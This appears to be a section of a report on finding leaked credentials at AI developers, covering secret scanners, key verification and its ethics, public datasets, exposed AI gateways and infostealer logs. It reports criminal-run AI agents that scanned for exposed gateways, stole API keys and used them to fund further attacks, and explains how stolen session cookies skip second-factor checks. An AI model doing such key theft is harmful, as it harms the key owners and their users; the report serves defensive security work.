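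Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, report scores almost as high as the Llama model's. Their classifier, built on the older model GPT-2, had an average precision of 99.7% and a recall of 95.9% on CredData, a public collection with 4,583 genuine credentials. However, its task appears to have been easier. It sorts strings into eight types of credential, such as passwords and private keys, and has no category for strings that are not credentials. The scanners that Biringa and Kul compare it with had a different task, which was to find the credentials among 19 million lines of code.

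### Why rare secrets lower precision

Half of the strings in Rahman and colleagues' test were genuine secrets, a far higher share than in real scans. When Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 2,000 TruffleHog results by hand, fewer than 3.4% were genuine. In *Keys on Doormats*, 0.09% of the candidates were working keys.

The effect on precision follows from simple arithmetic. Let q be the share of candidates that are genuine, r the classifier's recall, and f the share of harmless strings that it wrongly flags. Then

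precision = (r × q) / (r × q + f × (1 − q))

The Llama model wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless strings, so f is about 0.27%. At the same error rates, if it checked a million candidates containing 900 genuine secrets, it would flag 878 of the secrets and about 2,660 harmless strings, so about three in four alerts would be wrong.

| Where the share of genuine secrets comes from | Share genuine | Precision of the same classifier |
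|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues' test | 50% | 99.7% |
| SecretBench as a whole | 15.5% | 98.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' sample | 3.4% | 93% |
| *Keys on Doormats* | 0.09% | 25% |

The last row is only a rough guide. Four mistakes are too few to measure f accurately, and if the true rate were twice as high, precision would fall to about 14%. But most of the false candidates in *Keys on Doormats* were strings of the same easily recognised kind, and a classifier might reject nearly all of them. Rahman and colleagues trained a version of their model on data with fewer secrets, but they tested it on the same half-and-half mixture, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the last row is.

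Even 25% precision would be a big improvement on most of the 2023 scanners. Newer language models may do better still, but a developer has to test one on a realistic mixture of strings to know how it will perform.

### Asking the issuer whether a key works

None of these methods can show whether a key still works. For that, a scanner has to contact the issuer, usually in four steps:

1. It works out the likely issuer from the string's format.
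2. It sends that service a request that needs a valid key but changes nothing, such as a request for the account's identity.
3. It reads the status code, a three-digit number that comes with every reply. A code of 200 means that the service accepted the key, and 401 normally means that it refused it. An error caused by an overloaded server, or no reply at all, leaves the question open.
4. If the service allows it, the scanner asks for a list of the key's permissions.

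When Basak and colleagues set TruffleHog to report only verified secrets, its precision rose from 6% to 90% and its alerts fell from about 91,000 to 611, which one person could read in a few days. The remaining errors included made-up server addresses that TruffleHog had wrongly marked as verified.

The test also removed most of the genuine secrets. TruffleHog raised 5,426 genuine alerts before the test, and only about 550 (90% of 611) remained after it. Many of the others had probably stopped working, and some couldn't be tested because there was no known service to try them on. A private key for logging in to a server, for instance, doesn't contain the server's address. A team that looks only at verified results will never see such a key, even if the key gives access to the machine that stores a model's weights.

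GitHub offers similar tests for keys that its own scanner finds. It sends the key to the company that issued it, and the alert then shows whether the key is active (GitHub, *Introducing secret scanning validity checks for major cloud services*, 2023). In July 2025 it added checks for 45 types of key from more than 30 companies (GitHub, *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors*, 2025). The following month it added checks for keys from Groq, which sells fast access to AI models (GitHub, *Secret scanning adds 10+ new validators, including Square, Wakatime, and Yandex*, 2025).

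### What happened when researchers tested two million candidates

*Keys on Doormats* is the largest recent test of this kind outside code repositories. Demir and colleagues used the HTTP Archive, a public record of everything a browser receives when it loads popular websites. They ran TruffleHog on the September 2025 front pages of about 10 million sites, without contacting any service, and it flagged 557 types of credential. They then chose 14 services whose keys could do serious damage, including OpenAI. Before running TruffleHog's tests, they read the code for each one to make sure it was harmless.

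Of about 2 million candidates for the 14 services, 1,748 worked, or 0.09%. The rates differed enormously between services.

| Service | Candidates | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 84.9% |
| Slack | 130 | 66 | 50.8% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42.4% |
| Amazon Web Services | 1,515 | 283 | 18.7% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 17.5% |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% |
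| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% |

The GitHub rate is 119 divided by 1.9 million. The text gives it as 0.0001%, which doesn't fit the paper's table.

GitHub accounts for nearly all of the failures. TruffleHog was still searching for GitHub's old 40-character format, and web pages contain many such strings, including tracking numbers and file hashes. Without GitHub and Cloudflare, 1,609 of 7,518 candidates worked, or 21%. The overall rate of 0.09% therefore mostly reflects the loose GitHub pattern. Among strings that looked like OpenAI keys, about 18% worked.

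OpenAI's failures also had a different cause. The strings had the right format in every detail, so Demir and colleagues attribute the failures to real keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced. Their test couldn't confirm this because it recorded only whether the service accepted the key. A tracking number needs no further attention, but a revoked key may have worked for months while it was public, so a defender should check the logs from that time.

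A test can also fail because the service has blocked the tester. Demir and colleagues believe Alibaba, Razorpay and Twilio blocked them when they repeated their tests every day. TruffleHog had a related fault in 2023. If it couldn't reach the issuer, it didn't report the key, even if the key worked. A team that finds one of its own keys should therefore check its records or ask the issuer before closing the alert.

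The total of 1,748 is a minimum because the researchers tested keys for only 14 services and would have missed any key that a page assembles from fragments after loading.

### Whether outsiders may test a key

A company can test its own keys, since it can give itself permission. Testing is harder to justify for a researcher who finds a stranger's key on a public website, because it requires logging in to the stranger's account, even if only briefly.

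The argument for testing is mainly practical. Without it, Demir and colleagues would have had 2 million candidates and no way to tell which owners to warn. They sent notices only about verified keys, so that they wouldn't alarm people over tracking numbers. They tested keys with harmless requests, looked only at the status code, and stored none of the replies. A warning helps the owner of a working key far more than one such request harms them.

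The main objection to testing a leaked key is that its owner never agreed to the test. Computer-misuse laws in many countries depend on whether access was authorised, not only on whether it did harm, so good intentions may not protect the tester. The researchers' ethics board decided that the study didn't involve human subjects, but neither that decision nor the fact that a key was published by mistake gives anyone permission to use it.

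Testing can also cause trouble for the owner. The request appears in the owner's logs as a use of the key by an unknown party, and an investigator may have to rule out theft. If the owner planted the key as a decoy to catch thieves, the test sets off the alarm. If the scanner has picked the wrong issuer, the test sends a working key to a company that should not have it. Semgrep treats this risk as a reason to rule out overlapping formats before testing.

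It is also hard to decide how far to test. Once a key works, there is good reason to check what it can do, because that shows how urgent the warning is. Demir and colleagues state that they never used a key to reach privileged information, but they counted the private repositories that each GitHub token opened, which a status code alone can't show. The count made the danger much clearer, but it went further into the accounts than checking whether the tokens worked.

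The issuer can avoid most of these problems. It has a record of the keys it has issued, so it can look up a reported string without logging in to the customer's account. This amounts to matching against known secrets for every customer at once. The lookup can also show whether the key once existed and when it was revoked, which an outsider can't learn from a refusal. In GitHub's partner programme, GitHub sends each match to an address that the issuer provides, and the issuer decides what to do. GitHub's own validity checks run only after a repository's administrators turn them on, so someone on the owner's side has agreed to the test.

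An outsider who finds a key should report it to the issuer without testing it, if the issuer accepts such reports. Some issuers don't, and a single harmless request may then be the only way to find out whether a warning is urgent. Even then, listing the key's permissions or opening files is best left to the owner.

### Where scanners run

A scanner can check code before a developer saves a change, when the developer uploads it, or long afterwards. Catching a key earlier leaves less to clean up.

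A pre-commit check runs on the developer's computer and blocks any commit that contains a suspected secret. If it works, the key never leaves the computer and nobody has to revoke it. But each developer has to set it up. To use the scanner git-secrets, for example, Basak and colleagues had to install its checks separately in every repository. They also cite a 2021 survey at one company, where developers bypassed the warnings because so many were false alarms.

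Scanning at the push, when a developer uploads commits to the shared server, covers everyone without relying on checks on their laptops. Blocking the upload is the safest response to a match, but Ding and colleagues decided against it for the time being. A fault in the scanner could have stopped every programmer in the company from working. An attacker with access to the system could also have tested guesses at secrets by uploading them and seeing which were blocked. Their tool alerts the security team instead, but by then the key has already reached the server and the team has to revoke it.

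The tools that turn source code into a finished website can insert keys from a settings file, so scanning only the source code can miss them. Demir and colleagues found many keys that had become public this way. They recommend that companies also scan the finished files and stop the release if any contain a key.

Scanning the full history also finds keys that were deleted from the current code but remain in older versions, though it takes much longer. On a sample of 15 repositories, Gitleaks needed 46 minutes and ggshield nearly four hours. Language models are even slower. Rahman and colleagues' model took 0.19 seconds per candidate on one graphics card, which is negligible for a single commit but adds up to about four and a half days for 2 million candidates. A company can reduce this time by first using checksums and precise patterns to remove obvious non-secrets.

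A history scan can use looser patterns than a check that blocks people's work, because nobody is waiting for it to finish. A security team can sort through the extra alerts, starting with the verified ones. The team also has to repeat the scan periodically, since new patterns may reveal keys that earlier scans missed. Ding and colleagues planned regular scans because a developer may put a key into the code first and add it to the secret manager only after the push check has let it through.

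## Scanning public sources

A scanner checks only the sources it is given, so a developer has to work out where its credentials might have ended up. The developer can start with its own repositories, but an employee's hobby project may also contain a work key, and a stranger's dataset may include a copied web page with a key in it.

### Deciding what to scan

It makes sense for the developer to start with the sources it controls, where it can scan everything and fix what it finds, and then move on to sources that others control.

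| Source | How a key gets there | Who can take it down |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own repositories | An engineer commits it | The developer, but not from other people's copies |
| Personal repositories of staff and contributors | Someone uses a work key in a side project | The owner of the account |
| Software packages | The build copies a settings file into the release | The developer, but not from users' machines |
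| Web pages | A build tool inserts it into code sent to the browser | The site's owner, but not from web archives |
| Public datasets | Someone collects code, pages or chats that contain it | The publisher of each copy |
| Exposed servers | An administrator leaves a server that stores keys open to the internet | Whoever runs the server |

The developer should scan its private repositories too. Someone may later make one public along with its whole history, and an intruder in the company's systems could search them all. GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a hard-coded secret (one written directly into a file). About 28% of the incidents it recorded began outside repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira, where a scan of public sources won't find them.

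A company has an advantage over outsiders in scanning personal repositories because it knows who works for it. It can ask employees for their GitHub and Hugging Face account names and explain that it will scan only what is already public. Contractors, former employees and outside contributors are harder to track, and some may still hold working keys. Wiz recommends setting rules when people join, such as keeping personal projects in a separate account.

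### Why deleting a file leaves the key behind

Because Git keeps earlier versions of every file, a key that an engineer commits on Monday and deletes on Tuesday is still in Monday's commit. To remove it from the history, the engineer has to rewrite every commit from Monday onwards. This changes the commits' IDs, so colleagues have to replace their copies of the project.

Rewriting a repository's history doesn't remove a key from copies that other people have already made, such as forks and local clones. Gists, the short files that people share on GitHub, also have histories and forks. The logs of automated jobs can contain a key if a program printed it. For web pages, Demir and colleagues count removing a key without revoking it as only a partial fix, because caches and archives may keep the old page.

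*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company behind LiteLLM, the open-source tool involved in the Mercor breach, accidentally published a configuration file in May 2026 containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key, which it says allowed hackers to target users.

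In October an attacker used the key to enter the internal tool and took a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers of people who installed it. The release was available for about two hours, and Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach.

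The number of victims is unclear, because one organisation may download a package many times and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote. But detection had worked in May, so the company knew about the leak five months before the attack and could have closed this route by revoking one key. It makes sense to revoke a leaked key before cleaning up the files.

### Wiz's survey of leading AI companies

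In November 2025 Wiz published a survey of the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic. The survey left out the few companies with no presence on GitHub. Of the rest, 65%, or roughly 30 companies, had leaked at least one verified secret.

Wiz assumed that GitHub and other security vendors were already scanning these companies' main repositories, so it widened the search in three ways, which it calls depth, perimeter and coverage. Depth means searching beyond the current files, in full commit histories, forks, deleted forks, gists and the logs of automated jobs. Perimeter means including the public repositories of people connected with a company. Wiz began with the members each company listed publicly on GitHub, then looked for others among the company's followers and code contributors and checked whether they belonged to the company.

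Coverage means recognising types of key that common scanners miss. The overlooked AI service keys that Wiz found most often were for Perplexity, Weights & Biases, Groq and NVIDIA. Wiz also lists Chinese developers such as Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. A company that relies on a common scanner should therefore check that the scanner has a rule for every AI service its staff use.

A company may also need to add a scanning rule for its own keys, because outside scanners may not recognise a new key format. Employees use these keys all the time when they try out the company's product. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, leaked a key to its own service in a settings file for AI tools. Wiz recommends that AI companies send their key formats to the makers of scanners.

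The number of public repositories was a poor guide to whether a company had leaked anything. Wiz found no leak at a company with 60 public repositories and 28 GitHub members, but found one at a company with no public repositories and 14 members. The leaked key almost certainly came from someone's personal account, so a scan limited to the company's own repositories would have missed it.

Wiz found no leak at the company with 60 repositories and thinks it probably manages its secrets well. That is plausible, but one company is weak evidence. It may have been lucky, or Wiz may have missed a leak. The company with no repositories is more informative, because its confirmed leak shows that a company can leak a key without publishing any code.

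The 65% figure has limits. Wiz, which sells cloud security, names only a few of the companies with leaks and has not published full results by company, so outsiders can't check its count. It also doesn't say how many of the leaks were serious. An employee's key to a trial account would count the same as the token that opened a thousand private models. Wiz doesn't separate leaks in company repositories from leaks in personal ones either, so a reader can't tell how much the wider search contributed.

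Wiz counted only secrets it had verified, so false alarms probably didn't inflate the result. The true share may be higher, because a scan can miss secrets. But the list covers only private companies, so the figure may not apply to Google or Meta, which have much larger security teams and far more code.

### GitGuardian's count for 2025

GitGuardian counts leaks across all of public GitHub. It found 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets in public commits in 2025, a 34% rise on the year before and the largest annual increase it has recorded. Secrets for AI services rose 81% to 1,275,105, including 113,000 DeepSeek API keys.

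The growth of GitHub accounts for much of the overall rise in leaked secrets. Developers made about 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, and the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. But the number of AI-service secrets per commit rose by about 27%, which suggests that GitHub's growth doesn't fully explain the rise in leaked AI keys. More people probably had AI keys to leak, though GitGuardian's figures don't show how many keys were in use.

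| | Estimated from the growth rates, 2024 | Reported, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commits | 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +43% |
| New secrets | 21.4 million | 28.65 million | +34% |
| New secrets for AI services | 704,000 | 1,275,105 | +81% |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.8 | 14.8 | −6% |
| AI-service secrets per 1,000 commits | 0.52 | 0.66 | +27% |

Many of the 28.65 million probably no longer work or never did. GitGuardian sells scanning software and benefits from large numbers, but it publishes a validity figure for one newer source of leaks, configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Its configuration files typically list the tools an AI agent may use, and often contain the keys it needs for them.

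GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in these files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. It largely blames setup guides, which often tell users to paste a key straight into the file. Anyone who does this and then commits the whole folder has published the key. A developer can reduce the problem by scanning for these files by name and correcting the examples in its own documentation.

### Whether coding assistants cause leaks

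GitGuardian also found a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. This comparison doesn't show that the assistant doubles the risk of a leak.

Commit size may explain the difference, since an assistant can write hundreds of lines at once and a longer commit has more places for a key. The 1.5% baseline is also close to total secrets divided by total commits (1.48%), so GitGuardian may be counting secrets per hundred commits instead of the share of commits with a leak. In that case, a commit with ten keys counts ten times. If Claude Code commits contained 2.1 times as much code as the average commit, both groups would have the same rate per line.

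The kind of project also affects the leak rate. Someone building a chatbot needs keys to several services, while someone correcting a typing error in a manual needs none. Suppose that 5% of commits to AI applications leak a secret and 1% of other commits do, no matter who writes the code. If AI applications made up 55% of Claude Code commits and 12.5% of all commits, then 3.2% of Claude Code commits and 1.5% of all commits would leak a secret. These shares are invented, but they show that the mix of projects could explain the whole gap even if the assistant caused no leaks.

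Inexperience may also contribute. Coding assistants attract people who have never built software before and may not know to keep keys out of their code. They might have leaked more keys than average even without an assistant, although some of them wouldn't have written a program at all.

GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and publish. This is a good argument that developers are responsible for the leaks, but the tool could still be a cause. An assistant that often wrote keys into code would lead to more leaks even if a person approved every commit, especially if that person approved hundreds of lines at a time. The setup guides make this more plausible, since an assistant may follow the same bad examples as a person.

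A fairer test would compare the same developers before and after they adopted the assistant, on similar projects and with commits of similar size. Better still, a large company could give the assistant to a random half of its programmers and scan everyone's work. Until someone runs such a test, the 3.2% is mainly useful for deciding where to scan. Assisted commits contain more secrets on average, whatever the cause, so a security team has good reason to check them before they leave the programmer's computer.

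### Packages and web pages

A software package, the set of files that users install, may differ from the source code. If the packaging tool includes a local settings file, the release can contain a key that was never in the repository. Demir and colleagues cite earlier studies that found exposed credentials in mobile apps, browser extensions, code editor add-ons and container images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run). A developer should therefore unpack each release and scan the files that users will receive.

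To find credentials leaked on websites, a scanner has to load each page as a browser would and check every file that arrives. Of the exposures that Demir and colleagues found on web pages, 84% were in JavaScript, 8% in HTML and 7% in JSON. Only about 5% appeared in the first HTML response from the server, so a scanner that downloads just that response will miss nearly all exposures.

Bundles, the large files that build tools make by combining many smaller scripts, contained 62% of the JavaScript exposures, or about 52% of all exposures. Demir and colleagues recognised bundles by markers that popular build tools leave behind, so they may have missed some made with less common tools.

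The researchers argue that scanning source code would miss the keys in these bundles, which is true when the build tool takes a key from a settings file outside the repository. But a source scan could have caught any key that a programmer typed into the code, and those keys would end up in the bundle too. The researchers had only the finished web pages, so they couldn't tell how many keys got there each way. Eight of the 40 site owners who explained their leaks blamed the build, which confirms that the problem occurs, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

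The owners' replies show how easily keys leak. Many web frameworks publish only settings whose names begin with a certain prefix, such as "PUBLIC". One developer gave a private Cloudflare token this prefix, so the build tool put it into a public script. Another used an add-on that published every setting regardless of prefix, including keys the website didn't use. A third company had a form field for a public payment key, and some customers typed in their secret key instead.

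Some keys reach a website through third-party code, which accounted for 16% of exposures. The share was highest for OpenAI keys, at 24%. One company's script spread a single key to thousands of websites, whose owners may not have known it was there. A website's owner can remove the script, but if the key belongs to the script's supplier, only the supplier or the issuer can revoke it.

Demir and colleagues also measured how long the keys had been public. They took the first 15 characters of each working key and looked for them in nine older snapshots of the same pages, going back up to five years. Exposure averaged 12 months and ranged from one month to 60 months, the limit of the search. In the first month, the number of exposed keys fell by only about 10%.

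This average isn't quite the exposure time of a typical leaked key, because the researchers began with keys that still worked in September 2025. They would probably have missed a key that its owner revoked after a week, so the average is too high for leaked keys in general. But the keys they found were still public at the time, so their full exposure would be longer than the study could record. It is safe to conclude that many keys stay public for a year or more, but not that a newly leaked key usually will.

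One scan isn't enough, because exposed keys can reappear. In one study, exposures fell from 1,405 to 706 in the two weeks after researchers warned site owners, but six months later they were back up to 1,019. The researchers suspect that owners had accidentally published keys again. If the build settings don't change, the next release can republish a deleted key. The study covered only the front page of each site, but a developer can scan all its own pages, including test versions it meant to keep private.

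### Public datasets

People who build training datasets collect code, web pages and conversations in bulk, along with any keys in that material. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes Truffle Security's scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face. The scan covered 187 million files, totaling 7.6 petabytes, and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

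An owner may have little control over where a key goes. In one case, someone pasted code containing an Amazon cloud key into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and other people then copied the data about 18 times. The lending company that owned the key could have searched all its repositories without finding any of these copies. Removing the key from one dataset would have left it in the others, whereas revoking it would have made every copy useless.

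Many of the credentials probably mattered little. The scan found 8,594 working database logins, but many of the databases had names that suggested tutorials or hobby projects. The median MongoDB database was only 2.8 megabytes, though the largest was about 618 gigabytes.

Other credentials could have been used to harm many people besides their owners. The scan found 349 working GitHub tokens, 223 of which allowed changes to code, and 318 tokens that allowed publishing to Docker Hub, a public library of container images. Together, these tokens made up only 0.3% of the total. One of the highly privileged tokens belonged to a researcher at an AI lab that Ayrey doesn't name. Another 237 tokens gave write access to Hugging Face, where their holder might have been able to replace a model or dataset.

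Ayrey also reports a credential that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. The estimate is Truffle Security's own. The company sells secret scanning and has promised a separate account of the case.

Truffle Security also used some of the credentials to look up the sizes of databases and storage areas so it could judge how serious the leaks were, though Ayrey says it didn't read their contents. This produced much better evidence than a simple count would have, but it went further into strangers' systems than checking whether each credential worked.

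Few developers could repeat a scan of this size. Downloading 7.6 petabytes at ten gigabits per second would take about 70 days, and new datasets would appear in the meantime. A developer could instead start with datasets that contain source code or chatbot conversations, and with any that its own staff have published. It should also scan a dataset before releasing it, since it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

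Hugging Face has worked with Truffle Security to detect leaked keys. Its chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, added support to TruffleHog for scanning Hugging Face's storage buckets, which hold files outside ordinary repositories. Truffle Security then found many more keys in the buckets. A developer that had scanned only its datasets and models on Hugging Face would have missed any keys in its buckets.

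### Exposed AI gateways

An AI gateway is a server that passes requests from an organisation's programs to the companies that run AI models. The organisation stores its keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers on the gateway, then gives each program a separate key to the gateway. This reduces the number of places where the providers' keys can leak and lets the organisation set a budget for each program. But an intruder who takes over the gateway may get all the providers' keys.

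LiteLLM is one of the most popular gateways and can connect to more than 100 providers. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that Wiz found LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it monitors. Wiz also examined 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key from the software's setup or required no login.

Some of these may have been test servers with no valuable keys, and Wiz doesn't say how many belonged to AI developers. But an intruder may also be able to read confidential conversations, because questions and answers pass through the gateway. Shriki also found flaws that could let an intruder steal the credentials of the cloud account in which the gateway runs. LiteLLM has since fixed most of the problems, but a gateway stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update. Changing the default key isn't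 enough, because one flaw let strangers bypass the login for the part of LiteLLM that connects models to other tools.

A text scanner won't find an exposed gateway if nobody has published a key. The developer has to list the servers it runs, including those set up by individual teams, and check from outside its network which ones respond and whether they require a login. This check needs the server owner's permission, so it is suitable for a developer's own systems and not for the internet at large.

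Strangers can easily find gateways and other AI servers, because many of them answer standard requests with a description of what they run. The security company Zenity Labs reports in *Scanning for AI* that its decoy AI servers received tens of thousands of such requests from hundreds of network addresses between February and June 2026. The senders used these requests, which didn't exploit any flaw, to list servers and the models available on them, perhaps for later use.

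In November 2026, CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, described criminals who had automated the whole process. Some of the decoy servers in Amazon's MadPot network imitated services that provide access to AI models. Between 3 October and 5 November, these decoys received requests from AI agents that the criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool. The requests included the agents' notes on what they had been doing.

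Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains how the largest campaign worked. The agents looked for exposed gateways and other AI applications, copied the providers' keys from them, tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool. The criminals used this pool to pay for the AI models that ran the agents. They told the agents to concentrate on companies' live systems and to grade each key by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

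The notes name hundreds of targets, but Amazon says the criminals may not have broken into all of them. The evidence also comes mostly from the agents' own accounts, which may contain mistakes. But Amazon received the notes directly, so it didn't have to infer the criminals' methods from the damage. Amazon told the customers who might have been affected.

The agents described in Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) searched GitHub, software packages, container images and text-sharing websites as well as gateways, so criminals are already scanning many of the same sources as defenders. The agents treated a key as less valuable once it had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because its owner or another thief was likely to have found it. Developers therefore gain the most from finding a leak in its first few days.

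An old key can still be dangerous. The attacker in the LiteLLM case used a key about five months after the company published it. Demir and colleagues also found keys that still worked after years in public. A developer should scan new material quickly, but it shouldn't ignore a leak just because it is old.

For exposed servers, even a daily scan may be too slow. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*, a Czech article on a study by Amazon's cloud division, reports that the median time before someone contacted a new MadPot decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest contact came after 87 seconds. An ordinary server with a proper login should withstand such contact, but a gateway that accepts its default key could have every key it holds stolen before the next daily scan.

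Before a gateway goes online, the administrator should change the default master key, require a login for every part of the server and block access from the public internet unless there is a good reason to allow it. If a gateway has been open with weak settings, Digital Matters recommends replacing all the provider keys stored on it. Securing the gateway afterwards doesn't protect keys that someone has already copied.

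## Monitoring criminal sources

To find a key that malware has copied from an engineer's laptop, a developer has to search the data that criminals trade, or pay a company to do it. Much of this data comes as infostealer logs, one for each infected computer.

### From an infected computer to a sale

Most victims install the malware themselves. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) examines 53,896 logs from June to August 2025, in which the malware was often disguised as pirated software or a video game cheat. Tools for running Microsoft products without a licence were the most common bait, with 3,049 infections, followed by Grand Theft Auto with 2,623. The instructions often include switching off security software. Leaving it on may not prevent infection either, as the security company SpyCloud reports in Communications of the ACM's *The Infamous Infostealers* that at least 54% of the devices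 infected in the first half of 2024 had antivirus or similar software installed.

Infostealer developers usually rent their malware to other criminals, who often recruit a team to spread it, according to KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn’t Breached* (2025). KELA sells monitoring of criminal sources, as does Ruellan's employer, Flare. The criminals who rent the malware sell the resulting logs in bulk, by subscription or one account at a time. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found that a criminal with access to one victim can charge more by selling the accounts individually.

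Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025) describes a marketplace where sellers offered more than 180,000 logs in the first half of 2025, usually for about $10 each. Buyers can search the logs by website to find logins to a particular AI developer. Police action has disrupted this trade only temporarily. In May 2025, for example, the authorities seized about 2,300 web domains belonging to Lumma, a leading infostealer, but its operators were recovering two months later.

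### What a log contains

A log usually includes saved passwords, browser cookies, browsing history, a description of the computer and a list of its files. Many also include a screenshot from the moment of infection. Ruellan used these screenshots to work out what each victim had been trying to download.

Okta analysed a batch of logs that a seller gave away on 2 August 2026 to attract paying customers. The batch contained 5,871 folders, one per infected machine, from 162 countries. Okta counted the tokens that keep users logged in to various services and how many of them had not passed their expiry date.

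| Service | Login tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

OpenAI is missing from the table because it uses encrypted login tokens, which Okta counted separately. Okta found 2,937 of these, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to use it, because the service only needs to receive it back unchanged.

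Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens. That conclusion probably depends on counting Google accounts, which people also use for email and much else. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the machines. Okta also relied on the printed expiry dates, but an unexpired token may have stopped working because a service can end a session early.

The evidence is firmer for API keys. The scanner TruffleHog found 24 working keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, about one for every 245 machines. Most of these machines presumably belonged to ordinary users. A log from an engineer at an AI developer would probably contain more keys, and more dangerous ones.

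### Why a session cookie can defeat a second factor

A service usually checks the second factor only at login. If malware copies an engineer's session cookie after they log in with a password and a six-digit code, the thief can load the cookie into another browser and continue the same session.

*DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on the messaging app Telegram, found that 12.1% of posts sharing stolen accounts offered session cookies and the rest offered passwords. Some posts included instructions for using the cookies to skip the login.

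A service may notice when a session jumps between countries, but according to Okta, thieves can avoid this check by routing their traffic through a suitable location. A list of permitted network addresses is harder to get around. Device-bound sessions, which NIST points to as a remedy, would make a copied cookie useless on another machine. Chrome has supported them on Windows since version 145 in March 2026, but each website has to add support too. Until a site does, an employer who learns of an infection has to end the employee's sessions there as well as change the password.

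### Matching logs to a company

A developer can collect freely available logs itself, but most will find it easier to buy a feed from a monitoring company. One such company, KELA, has more than a billion records of stolen accounts. Even specialists have trouble keeping up, because some marketplaces block automated copying.

Have I Been Pwned, Troy Hunt's public service for checking leaked data, is also a cheaper option. In *Experimenting with Stealer Logs in Have I Been Pwned*, Hunt describes how he added stolen logins to the service. An organisation can search it for its own email addresses after proving that it controls the domain, the part after the @ sign.

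A typical entry gives a website, an email address and a password. To find employees, the developer searches the email addresses for its own domain. It should also search the website column for internal addresses, such as a private code host or a staff-only login page. This can reveal a contractor whose email address belongs to another company. When Hunt searched for one large American company, he found 2,850 staff email addresses and dozens of web addresses containing the company's name, including its own areas on Microsoft Azure and Salesforce.

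Lists like Hunt's leave out cookies and API keys, which are in other files of the original log. A developer needs the full log to find these. It can then filter the cookies by the site that set them and search the other files for strings in the format of its own keys.

The next step is to remove duplicates, since criminals copy and recombine one another's data. Hunt began one update with 744 files containing 23 billion rows. Extracting the valid rows left 9.7 billion, which contained 789 million different pairs of website and email address. He added only 493 million of these to his service, partly because 220 million were already there from the month before. A company can filter out duplicates by keeping a hash of every login it has already dealt with. If a known email address reappears with a new password, the employee may have changed the password on a machine that was still infected.

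A full log usually records when the infection happened, which may be long before anyone offered the log for sale. If the company's records show that an employee last changed a password after that date and on a clean computer, the stolen password no longer works. Investigators can also use the infection date to decide where to start looking in the access logs. A combined list of passwords often has no dates, so the company has to assume that any password still in use is at risk.

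Finally, the company has to find the infected machine. The log may include the machine's name, user name, network address and operating system, which the company can check against its equipment inventory. If nothing matches, the machine may belong to the employee. Hunt quotes a case study from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, in which an employee used her personal laptop for remote work. She downloaded what she thought was the text editor Notepad++, but it contained malware that stole her work password from her browser.

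The company has no automatic right to examine an employee's home computer, so it needs the employee's help to clean it. It also has to handle the log carefully, because the websites listed there may reveal the employee's health, religion or sex life. One subscriber who helped Hunt check the data had more than 1,100 rows under his email address. An investigator can search the log for work accounts and leave the rest unread.

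### An infected employee at Context.ai

In February 2026, malware infected the computer of an employee at Context.ai, which makes AI tools for office work. According to Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The log of data stolen by the malware contained a Google Workspace login and credentials for several developer tools.

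In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud account. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the intruder probably took some users' access tokens. One token apparently gave access to the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company, because a Vercel employee had granted Context.ai's product full permissions.

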